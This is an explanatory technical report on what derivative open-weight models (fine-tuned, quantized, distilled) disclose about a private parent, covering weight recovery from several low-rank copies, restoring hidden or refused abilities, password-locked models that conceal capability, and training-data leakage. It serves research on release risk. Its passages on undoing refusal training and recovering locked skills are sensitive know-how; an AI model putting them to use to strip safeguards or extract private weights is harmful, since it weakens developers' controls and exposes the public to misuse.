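# What a fine-tuned or distilled open-weight release discloses about the model behind it

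## Derivative models and the three things a release can disclose

A derivative model is an AI model made from an existing one, called the parent, either by changing the parent's internal numbers or by training another model on text the parent produces. Some developers of large language models keep their strongest model on their own servers and publish a derivative for anyone to download. This gives the public a capable model, and the developer hopes it keeps the parent private. Whether the parent stays private depends on how the developer made the derivative and on what someone who downloads it is able and willing to do with it.

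### Weights, training and open-weight release

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, for its strength. A large model has billions of weights, and a computer needs both the weights and the architecture (the plan of layers and connections) to run the model. An algorithm sets the weights during training by comparing the network's output with the training data and adjusting them slightly to make the next error smaller.

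Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network trains on billions or trillions of examples, mostly text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which continues a text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training adds this training through methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training that starts from the existing weights, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training usually needs less computation than pretraining but a good deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

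An open-weight model is one whose finished weights anyone can download. A developer can instead keep the weights private and let users send requests to the model over the internet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight from fully open-source models, because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. It also stresses that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Developers cannot recall downloaded weights, but they can withdraw a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm.

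### Routes from parent to derivative

Full fine-tuning continues the parent's training and may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, described in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a weight matrix in the parent (a rectangular table of numbers), the adapted matrix is W′ = W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and B and A have rank 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 65,500. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the method reduced the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

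Compression reduces the storage or computation a model needs. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes the weights that contribute least. The loss in performance can be slight. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, which describes two compressed builds of one model, reports that storing weights at about 4 bits each caused an average performance loss across 15 benchmarks of 0.2% in the larger build and 1.0% in the smaller.

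In distillation, the developer instead trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs may be finished answers or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next piece of text. The student has its own weights, often far fewer than the teacher's.

| Route | What the developer does | Are the parent's weights in the published file? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Continues training the parent | Yes, shifted by the further training |
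| Low-rank adapter, merged | Trains a small addition and adds it to the parent's weights | Yes, with a low-rank change on top |
| Low-rank adapter, alone | Publishes only the addition | No, and the file does not run without the parent |
| Quantization | Stores the weights at lower precision | Yes, rounded |
| Pruning | Deletes some weights | Yes, the ones that remain |
| Distillation | Trains a student on the parent's outputs | No |

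A developer whose parent model is private gains little by publishing an adapter alone, since nobody else could run it. To release a usable model, it has to publish the merged weights, which contain the parent's weights in altered form. Developers also combine routes. A student that starts out as a pruned copy of its teacher, for example, contains some of the teacher's weights, changed by training.

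Derivation is very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and one IBM model had 146 derivatives. The trees include fine-tuned models, quantized models, adapters and merges, which combine the weights of several models. Such counts leave out distilled students. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for instance, treats a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. Records are incomplete even for models that do inherit weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent.

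### Two meanings of "base model"

An invented case will help here. A developer has a private model, Heron, with 200 billion weights. It pretrained Heron on public text and on an archive of engineering manuals that it had licensed in confidence, and then post-trained it to answer questions. Heron is good at law, programming and chemistry. The developer now publishes two derivatives:

- Heron-Legal is a fine-tuned copy. The developer trained Heron further on contracts, and on examples of declining chemistry questions.
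- Wren is a distilled student with 8 billion weights. The developer pretrained it on public text and then trained it on two million of Heron's answers about contracts and code.

People use "base model" to mean two things here. Researchers usually mean the pretrained checkpoint, the saved state of a network when pretraining ends. In this sense, Wren's base model is the 8-billion-weight network before any training on Heron's answers. But people also call Heron, the larger private model from which Wren learned, the "base" of Wren. The repository's "base_model" field adds to the confusion. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders enter whatever model their file came from, whether or not it was only pretrained, and the field allows for four relations (fine-tune, adapter, quantized version, merge), none of which is distillation.

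Here, "base model" means the pretrained checkpoint, and "parent" means whichever model a release came from. Without separate names, a sentence such as "the base model remains private" can be true but misleading. Heron stays private when Wren comes out, but the download contains Wren's own base model, altered by later training. Meta's Muse Glimmer is a real example of a student like Wren. Raschka points out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that its teacher, Muse Spark, was available only through Meta's own interface when Glimmer appeared.

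### The claim and its readings

The claim under test is that publishing a derivative discloses nothing about its parent beyond what the published file contains and what people can reproduce from it. Whether this is true depends largely on what "contains" and "reproduce" mean.

Read narrowly, the file contains the behaviour the model shows when run as shipped, and reproducing it means collecting that behaviour by asking questions. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) takes a similar view. It presents a method for passing a fine-tuned model's specialised knowledge to another model without the original training data, and argues that because the method works through ordinary queries, it "cannot extract knowledge beyond what the source model already exposes". That is reasonable as a statement about queries, but someone who holds the weights can also examine them directly, train the model further, or compare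 the file with other files.

On a broad reading, the file contains all the information in its numbers, and reproduction covers anything that anyone can derive from them, however much work it takes. This version is much harder to refute and correspondingly less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish.

### Transfer, recovery and inference

Disclosure through a derivative takes three forms, and the claim can hold for one while it fails for another.

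Transfer means gaining the parent's abilities. Heron-Legal declines chemistry questions, but its weights are still Heron's with modest changes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who held that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and mostly adds a thin wrapper over them, so a little further training on a relevant task restores abilities that seemed lost. If this is true of Heron-Legal, the developer has unintentionally published much of Heron's chemistry ability. Wren gains Heron's skill with contracts and code to the extent that the two million answers convey it and Wren's 8 billion weights can hold it. Those answers hardly touch on chemistry, so there is less reason to expect Wren to have Heron's chemistry ability.

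Recovery means getting back the parent's actual weights, exactly or within a small error. Heron-Legal is numerically close to Heron, but a single fine-tuned copy does not show how far each weight moved, because many combinations of a parent and a change add up to the same file. More copies can narrow this down. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that outsiders with several low-rank fine-tuned copies of one parent could restore its original weights almost exactly, which they distinguish from restoring only its abilities. No comparable method applies to Wren, whose weights differ from Heron's in number and layout. Countless different teachers could have written the same two million answers. Using Wren to build something that behaves like Heron might be possible for an outsider, but it would count as transfer rather than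 recovery.

With inference, an outsider learns facts about the parent. Heron's size is easy to learn, because anyone who opens Heron-Legal can count its layers and weights. Learning about the training data is harder, but possible. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to select, from a large body of text, a subset that can stand in for a model's undisclosed fine-tuning data. In some cases, a model trained on the substitute performed nearly as well as the original. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) addresses the case of someone who has Heron-Legal but not Heron, and who wants to know whether a particular record was in Heron's pretraining data. That person can examine the model only after fine-tuning, but it can still leak some of this information.

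Distillation can pass on training data as well. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher recites its own training data, any student trained on its outputs is trained on that data too. If Heron quoted the confidential manuals in its answers about code, passages from them may have ended up in Wren. The developer would then have broken its licence, even if Wren were too weak to cause concern.

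Recovery is the most complete of the three, because whoever has Heron's weights also has its abilities and can study it at leisure. Someone could gain those abilities without the weights, though, since a retrained Heron-Legal might do chemistry as well as Heron does while Heron's exact weights stay unknown.

### What a release newly discloses

So far nothing separates what a release adds from what people could have done anyway. The definition that follows is this report's own and not a standard one. What people can reproduce from a release depends on the file (F), on everything else that is public (P), including other models, data and tools, and on the budget (B) of whoever works on it, counting money, computing power, skill and time. Write R(F, P, B) for everything within that person's reach: abilities, weights and facts. What the release newly discloses is then

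R(F, P, B) minus R(P, B),

or in words, what someone can reach with the file, less what the same person could have reached for the same budget without it.

This resembles marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. The definition here is broader because newly disclosed material need not be dangerous. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI made a broadly similar comparison for biology between a fine-tuned version and existing open models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The definition here also shares a weakness with marginal risk. Each release enlarges P, so the releases in a long series can each add little but together add a great deal, a problem the International AI Safety Report also raises.

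How much Heron-Legal newly discloses rises with the user's budget and then falls, as these invented scores show. Suppose Heron scores 80 out of 100 on a chemistry test. The best unrelated open model scores 40 as downloaded and 50 after $5,000 of further training. Heron-Legal scores 15 as downloaded, because it refuses most questions, and 75 after the same training. Wren goes from 30 to 42. For someone who spends nothing, neither release adds any chemistry ability beyond the best unrelated open model. For someone with $5,000, Heron-Legal adds 25 points and Wren still adds none. Someone with several hundred million dollars could train a model of Heron's class from scratch, so Heron-Legal would save them time and money but add little ability.

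This is why the claim is nearly true by definition if the budget has no limit. Whatever anyone ever gets out of a file, by whatever effort, is by that very fact something people can reproduce from it. No result could count as a counterexample. For facts about the parent there is even a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality of information theory. If X is the parent and Z is the outcome of any computation on the file and the public material, then

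I(X; Z | P) ≤ I(X; F | P),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, given what is public already. Computation cannot add information about Heron that Wren's file lacks. That does set a real ceiling, since details of Heron that left no trace in Wren are safe from any budget. But the theorem gives no hint of how close to the ceiling an outsider with a few thousand dollars would come.

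In practice, what people do with a published model is limited mostly by their resources. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this laborious. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so for now their misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Someone with an ample budget for Wren might not have enough to load Heron-Legal.

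The claim becomes testable once it specifies a budget. For example, a single success would refute the claim that nobody with $5,000 and a month can raise Wren's chemistry score above what the best other open model reaches with the same money and time. Failed attempts are weaker evidence for the claim, because they depend on how good the testers were at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers also need to put the same effort into the comparison model. If they work harder on Wren, they will credit its release with abilities that were already public.

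## What a fine-tuned or compressed copy keeps of its parent

Every weight in Heron-Legal, the fine-tuned copy in the invented example, started at its value in Heron. What an outsider gains from the file depends on how far fine-tuning moved those weights, and on whether it destroyed Heron's other abilities or only stopped them from showing up in answers to ordinary questions.

### The parent's weights plus a change

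Take one weight matrix W in the parent. After fine-tuning, the same matrix in the copy is

W′ = W + ΔW,

where ΔW is the total change that training made. Full fine-tuning leaves every entry of ΔW free. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means 16,777,216 free numbers. Under low-rank adaptation ΔW is the product BA, and at rank 16 that leaves 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 free numbers, or 0.78% of the full count.

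Once the developer merges the adapter, nearly all 16.8 million entries of W′ differ from those of W. But the layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, and the output of BA depends on only 16 weighted sums of them. When all 16 sums are zero, the copy's layer gives the same output as the parent's. Real inputs seldom meet this condition, and the method does not limit how strongly the sums affect the layer's output, so a low-rank change can still alter behaviour a great deal.

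The size of the change is a separate matter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured it for models whose developers had published both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. Their measure is

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|),

where W_B holds the base model's weights, W_I holds those of the instruction-trained version, and the sums run over all entries. Identical matrices give 0, and σ approaches 1 if one matrix is far larger than the other. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the average was 0.016, and the pairs they compared all stayed below 0.03. Because the denominator adds up both models, 0.016 means that a typical weight moved by about 3.2% of its own size. That is a small shift for a stage of training that turned a text-continuing model into an assistant.

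Wu and colleagues then used the similarity by fine-tuning the base model and adding the resulting change in its weights to the instruction-trained version. With this change, the instruction-trained version of Qwen-3-4B, a model from Alibaba, averaged 69.4 on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests, compared with 68.0 before any further training and 65.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. A change computed for one set of weights would be unlikely to help another unless both worked in much the same way, so the result suggests that the two versions share their internal workings as well as having similar weights.

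### Skills that stop showing

A small shift in the weights makes it plausible that old abilities survive, but does not prove it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for lost abilities inside networks small enough to analyze in detail. In one experiment they pretrained a network to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some runs they built the fine-tuning data so that *b* always occurred one more time than *a*. The network could then get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

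The network seems to have done roughly that. When b had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned network did well only on strings where the rigged relationship held. Jain and colleagues call this added step a wrapper. If C is the old skill and g is the wrapper, the network computes g(C(x)), where g is "add one" in this case.

They checked for the old skill in three ways. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the network better at counting a again and worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's intermediate values, could still read off the number of a's. When retrained on its original task, the network regained full accuracy in about 3,000 steps, or in 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining. A comparison network that had learned only to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the setting that controls how far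 each training step moves the weights), so even in the slower case the surviving skill saved about a third of the steps.

A test on small language models that write children's stories comes closer to a real release. Jain and colleagues used several methods to fine-tune these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before the retraining, the share of stories that still contained a twist ranged from 12% to 69% across the models, so the fine-tuning had hardly worked on some of them. The two models at 12% make the fairest comparison, because a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, the two were at 44% and 56%, and the control was at 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 81% and 69%, and the control was at 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. The earlier pretraining gave the two models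 a head start, which matters most to someone with a small budget.

Jain and colleagues obtained these findings using learning rates 10 and 100 times lower than in pretraining, which they describe as common practice. At the higher rate, the probe found less of the old skill when that skill was of little use for the new task, so a developer who fine-tunes more aggressively may remove more of it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran a related test on models with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, which for programming had only about 1 billion weights. They used the score with the password as a known ceiling, then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and measured how close its score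 came to that ceiling.

Ordinary prompting would have greatly underestimated what such a copy could do. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred, perhaps because each one carries less information. Demonstrations from one part of a problem set usually unlocked the other parts too, often even when each part had its own password.

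Some attempts at unlocking fell short. Models trained on reference critiques of faulty code never reached their full ability at that task, and models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, stayed well below theirs. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to mark answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming skill but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model's attempts were so rarely right that there was little to reward.

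In a toy network of 18 million weights, unlocking the skill took two to four times as much training data when it had been locked from the start of training as when it had been locked by later fine-tuning. Heron-Legal is a case of later fine-tuning, since its developer started from a Heron that was already good at chemistry. However, a password lock is an artificially simple switch. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had first trained their models to do well on the hidden tasks, which may make those skills easier to bring back than skills that faded as a side effect of other training.

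### Skills that fine-tuning damages

Side effects of that kind can be severe. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rank-64 adapters to fine-tune a separate copy of each of two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each of 12 narrow tasks, then tested the copies on 15 general benchmarks. One of the tasks, sorting contract text into ten types, resembles the training of Heron-Legal. The table shows how training on 4,000 examples of that task changed four of the general scores, and the effect of a later repair.

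| Model | Benchmark | Base model | After training on contracts | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 51.4 | 53.8 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.8 | 55.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH (competition problems) | 39.3 | 3.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 54.7 | 40.1 | 49.5 |
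| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 64.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 36.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 |

Tang and colleagues repair the copy without changing its fine-tuned weights. They attach a side network of about 10 million weights, which takes in the copy's internal values and adds a correction just before the output. A second network, trained on repairs of nine other fine-tuned copies, generates this side network, so a new copy needs no further training. A gate switches the correction off for prompts in the copy's speciality.

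Qwen's mathematics score fell from 39.3 to 3.6, then returned to 39.4 with the side network. A network of 10 million weights could hardly solve competition problems alone, so the copy must have kept most of the ability it needed without using it. Perhaps a model trained to answer with one of ten labels stops writing out solutions. Llama's MMLU score, by contrast, stayed at 28, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Either fine-tuning destroyed that knowledge or this kind of repair cannot recover it, and the experiment does not show which.

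Tang and colleagues held out three of the tasks in their main comparison. Across those tasks and both models, the six repaired copies reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned copies' average score on their own tasks. The published scores imply that, before the repair, the six copies reached about 82% of the base models' average general score.

The 93.4% average suggests that a copy with poor general scores can still hold much of its parent's ability, but it does not measure what an outsider could get from a released file. The method compares the copy's internal values with those of the original base model on 150 prompts, and someone who downloads Heron-Legal does not have Heron. Some of the average also reflects new learning, because the repair networks were trained on labelled examples from the general benchmarks or close substitutes. This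 explains how a repaired Qwen could score 14 points above its own base on the science questions.

Broader training data can do damage too. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B with a low-rank adapter on 2,000 general examples, its average score fell from 66.4 to 59.6 on coding tests and from 73.8 to 71.2 on mathematics. Low-rank training of Llama 3.1 8B on programming data lowered even its coding average, from 50.9 to 41.5. Llama's overall average rose slightly after training on the general examples, so the effect depends on the model and the data.

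How long the parent trained may also matter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), cited by Tang and colleagues, found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. It used saved states of three open models, including OLMo-1B at six points between 0.04 trillion and 3.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining. If the pattern holds for larger models, heavily pretrained parents could lose more in fine-tuning than the small networks of Jain and colleagues did.

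Heron's developer could not rely on such losses to protect Heron, because forgetting is uneven and the developer does not choose which abilities it affects. A low chemistry score for Heron-Legal would be weak evidence that the model had lost its chemistry knowledge, since Qwen's mathematical ability only seemed almost gone when it scored 3.6.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization is the extreme case of a change that preserves the parent's abilities, because ΔW is only rounding error. Suppose the weights in one block lie between −0.08 and 0.08. Four bits allow 16 levels, about 0.0107 apart, so a simple scheme would store a weight of 0.031 as 0.0267. No weight changes by more than half a step, or about 0.0053.

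If the weights spread evenly over that range, the average rounding error is about 7% of the average weight's size. This is roughly twice the shift that Wu and colleagues measured between Llama's base and instruction-trained weights, yet rounding barely affects a model's behaviour, which post-training changes thoroughly. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect because rounding errors have no common direction and largely cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products, whereas training adjusts the weights together towards one goal.

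Rounding can reduce a model's performance only slightly. Meta's two compressed builds of Muse Glimmer lose an average of 0.2% and 1.0% across 15 tests. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the full-precision model needs 64 GB of graphics memory, while the two builds run in 32 GB and 24 GB. The losses are Meta's own figures, and the loss on an individual test could be larger than the average.

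Meta also publishes the full-precision Muse Glimmer, so the compressed builds disclose nothing further about it. If Heron's developer kept Heron private and published only a 4-bit build, however, that build would preserve nearly all of Heron's abilities and reveal each weight to within half a rounding step. Heron's exact weights would remain unknown, since many different numbers round to the same level, but this would matter to few users.

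### Recovering the parent from several copies

Subtracting any rank-16 matrix from W′ gives a possible parent, so one copy with a merged low-rank update is not enough to identify the true parent. Spectral DeTuning, a method from Horwitz and colleagues, uses several copies to rule out the false candidates.

For example, suppose W is a 3×3 matrix and the developer publishes three copies. Each copy is identical to W except that 6 has been added to one cell, the top left in the first copy, the middle in the second, and the bottom right in the third. Each change has rank 1. An outsider knows the rank but not W or the changes.

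1. The outsider averages the three copies. The average equals W except in the three diagonal cells, which are each 2 too high.
2. The outsider subtracts this average from each copy. For the first copy, that leaves 4 in the top left cell and −2 in the other two diagonal cells. The closest rank-1 matrix keeps the 4 and drops the rest, so it becomes the first estimate of that copy's change.
3. The outsider removes each estimated change from its copy and averages the results. The diagonal cells are now only 2/3 too high.
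4. The outsider repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new average. The error falls to 2/9, then to 2/27, and so on towards zero.

This would fail with only the first two copies. Training could have produced them from the true parent, W, by adding 6 to a different cell in each copy. It could also have produced them from a false parent, with 6 already added to both cells, by subtracting 6 from a different cell in each copy. The changes have rank 1 in both cases, so the first two copies can't distinguish the true parent from the false one, but the third rules out the false parent.

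For real layers, Horwitz and colleagues look for the W and the changes Mᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with each Mᵢ of rank r or less.

Solving for W and every Mᵢ at once is hard, but either can be found exactly when the other is fixed. With W fixed, the best Mᵢ comes from the singular value decomposition of W′ᵢ − W, which splits the matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size; the method keeps the r largest. With every Mᵢ fixed, the best W is the average of the W′ᵢ − Mᵢ. The method alternates between these two steps, starting with a rank lower than r and raising it whenever progress stalls. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion, over 95% of layers reached high precision when the rank was raised gradually, compared with under 40% when it was not.

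The outsider doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. Subtracting one copy from another cancels the parent and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two ranks. Horwitz and colleagues combined these limits over all pairs and found the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations they tested. The same subtraction shows when a copy came from another parent, because the difference then has full rank.

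The next table gives the errors as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error per weight, averaged over layers. Lower is better, and a drop of 2 means the typical error is ten times smaller.

| Parent | Copies used | Error if a fine-tuned copy stands in for the parent | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
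| Mistral-7B, instruction training | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference training | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

Recovery reduced the typical error for the instruction-trained Mistral by a factor of about 8,000. Horwitz and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the errors so that a few bad layers would not dominate the result, so the table can miss layers where the method failed. They therefore compared outputs too, and the recovered models' images and text closely matched the parents'. The method needs no training data and does not run the model. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes with the layers spread over a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

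These parents were all public, so the researchers could measure the error exactly. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from an online marketplace where users share adapters they made, which makes that test fairly realistic. For language models, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had published several low-rank fine-tuned versions of a private parent. They presented the attack as a warning about a practice that might develop.

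The method does not work on a single release, and copies of that release made by other people do not help. If a thousand people fine-tune Heron-Legal and publish the results, the method would return Heron-Legal, because that is the model those copies share. It could recover Heron only if Heron's developer published several merged low-rank copies of Heron itself, say for law, medicine and finance. The number needed varies with the model. For the preference-trained Mistral, the recovered model behaved like its parent only once eight copies were available.

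Full fine-tuning is the other case that Horwitz and colleagues leave open, and they call it probably the hardest. Every new copy gives the outsider 16,777,216 known numbers per matrix. If the copy came from rank-16 training, it adds at most 131,072 unknowns, so the outsider soon has enough known numbers to determine W. A fully fine-tuned copy adds as many unknowns as known numbers, so collecting more copies never provides enough to determine W. Averaging the copies helps only to the extent that their changes cancel. Even with low-rank changes, averaging five copies of the image classifier only reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about four. An attack on full fine-tuning would need to exploit some other regularity in the changes.

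### A base model by approximation

Someone who has only one release can still try to recover the base model's behaviour. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without its base model. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released a modified version called gpt-oss-20b-base (VentureBeat, 2025). In line with the wrapper idea, he reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a very small low-rank change might be enough to make the model continue ordinary text again.

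The result continues ordinary text, no longer reasons step by step by default, and produces material that OpenAI's version would refuse to write. In short tests, Morris found that it could reproduce passages from three of six books word for word. Traces of the post-training remain. In a dialogue format, the model sometimes answers like a polite assistant, though a true base model might do that too if its training data included enough online dialogues. It can still do reasoning tasks in OpenAI's prompt format, with some loss of quality.

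The name could be taken to mean that Morris had extracted OpenAI's base model. After questions and criticism on the social network X, he clarified that he did not claim to have the original weights. He said he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". The distribution is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations of a text.

The weight arithmetic supports the narrower claim. If OpenAI's post-training added ΔW to the base weights, recovering those weights would require adding −ΔW. Morris trained his change to produce a kind of behaviour, and many different changes can produce similar behaviour. The model can still reason in OpenAI's format, which suggests that his change sits on top of the post-training without cancelling it.

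Even the narrower claim is beyond outside checking. A standard measure of the error would be

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)),

averaged over many texts, where p(t) is the probability that OpenAI's base model gives to the next piece of text t, and q(t) is the probability that Morris's version gives to it. Anyone can compute q, but only someone with the unpublished base model can compute p. Training almost any assistant on ordinary text would make it sound more like a base model, so a natural style does not show that D is small.

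The book passages are firmer evidence, but about the training data rather than the base model. Morris made only a small change, using general web text, which is unlikely to have taught the model long passages from particular books. Most likely gpt-oss-20b had already memorized them when OpenAI released it. If so, Morris learned something about the parent's training data that the released model did not readily show. That inference does not depend on how closely his version matches the base.

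Morris planned to apply the same treatment to instruction-trained models such as Qwen's and compare the results with his own. For several of those models, the developer has also published the base model, so anyone could compute both p and q and measure the error.

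## What distillation passes from teacher to student

Wren, the distilled student in the invented example, learned only from Heron's written answers. A developer that owns the teacher can train the student in other ways, and the choice affects how much the student can learn.

### Three ways to train a student

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to give the same probabilities as the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), added a temperature, T, to the conversion:

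pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the teacher's scores for three candidate tokens are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2 they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the less likely tokens count for more in training. They are worth learning because they show which alternatives the teacher came close to choosing. At every position in the text, the student minimises

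L = T² Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where q holds the teacher's probabilities and p the student's, both at temperature T. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor T² keeps the training signal from fading as T rises.

Some developers swap p and q, which gives the reverse KL divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). The original penalises a student heavily for ruling out text the teacher might well write, while the reverse penalises it for writing text the teacher rarely would. A small student can keep the reverse loss low by learning one of the teacher's ways of solving a problem and ignoring the others.

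Outsiders can rarely match probabilities. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, point out that proprietary models often withhold them, and that different model families split text into different tokens. The usual substitute is to train on the teacher's written answers. If x is a prompt, r the teacher's reasoning and y its final answer, the student minimises

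L = −Σ log P(r, y | x),

where P is the probability the student gives to that text and the sum runs over all the examples. Developers often keep only the examples in which the teacher's final answer is correct. Each position now gives the student one token instead of a full set of probabilities. In the example above, the token with probability 0.117 would turn up in about one answer in nine, so the student needs many samples to learn what the probabilities would have told it at once.

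Both methods train the student on text it did not write. When it later writes for itself and makes a slip, it has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training. On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues developed for language models in 2024, deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher supply probabilities for each step of it. With the reverse divergence the objective is

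L = E[Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)],

where E is the average over texts the student writes, and pₜ and qₜ are the two models' probabilities at step t.

| Form | What the student learns from | What the trainer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities on existing text | Probabilities, and normally a shared vocabulary |
| Written answers | Text the teacher wrote | Text |
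| On-policy | The teacher's probabilities on the student's own text | Probabilities throughout training |

Heron's developer could have used any of these for Wren, and Meta could have done the same for Muse Glimmer. Someone with access only to Heron's text is mostly limited to written answers.

### The share of the gap a student closes

Test scores alone do not show how much a student gained from its teacher, because the student could already do something before distillation. A simple measure allows for this:

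share of gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before).

A share of 0 means distillation made no difference, and 1 means the student caught up. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, give all the scores needed to work it out. They trained Qwen3 models with the reverse KL divergence, each on the next larger model. For mathematics they trained on 7,473 grade-school problems and tested on 581 olympiad problems. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion weights, rose from 21.17% to 25.47%, and its teacher scored 36.83%. The share is therefore

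(25.47 − 21.17) / (36.83 − 21.17) = 4.30 / 15.66 = 27%.

The same calculation for the other students gives these results. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Student and teacher (billions of weights) | Olympiad: before → after (teacher) | Share | HumanEval: before → after (teacher) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | 21.2 → 25.5 (36.8) | 27% | 33.5 → 37.2 (57.9) | 15% |
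| 1.7 and 4 | 36.8 → 39.4 (48.0) | 23% | 57.9 → 60.4 (73.8) | 15% |
| 4 and 8 | 48.0 → 48.0 (49.9) | 0% | 73.8 → 75.6 (82.9) | 20% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the shrinking gains that matching probabilities helps most when the student is small. This is less clear when the gains are measured as shares of the gap between teacher and student. On the olympiad problems, the teacher with 8 billion weights was less than 2 points ahead of its student, so there was little gap to close. On programming, the gain in points halves as the students grow, but the share of the gap closed does not fall. The two smaller students also had all their weights trained, while the larger ones had only low-rank adapters trained. The results come from single runs on small tests, and the largest programming gain in the table is six problems.

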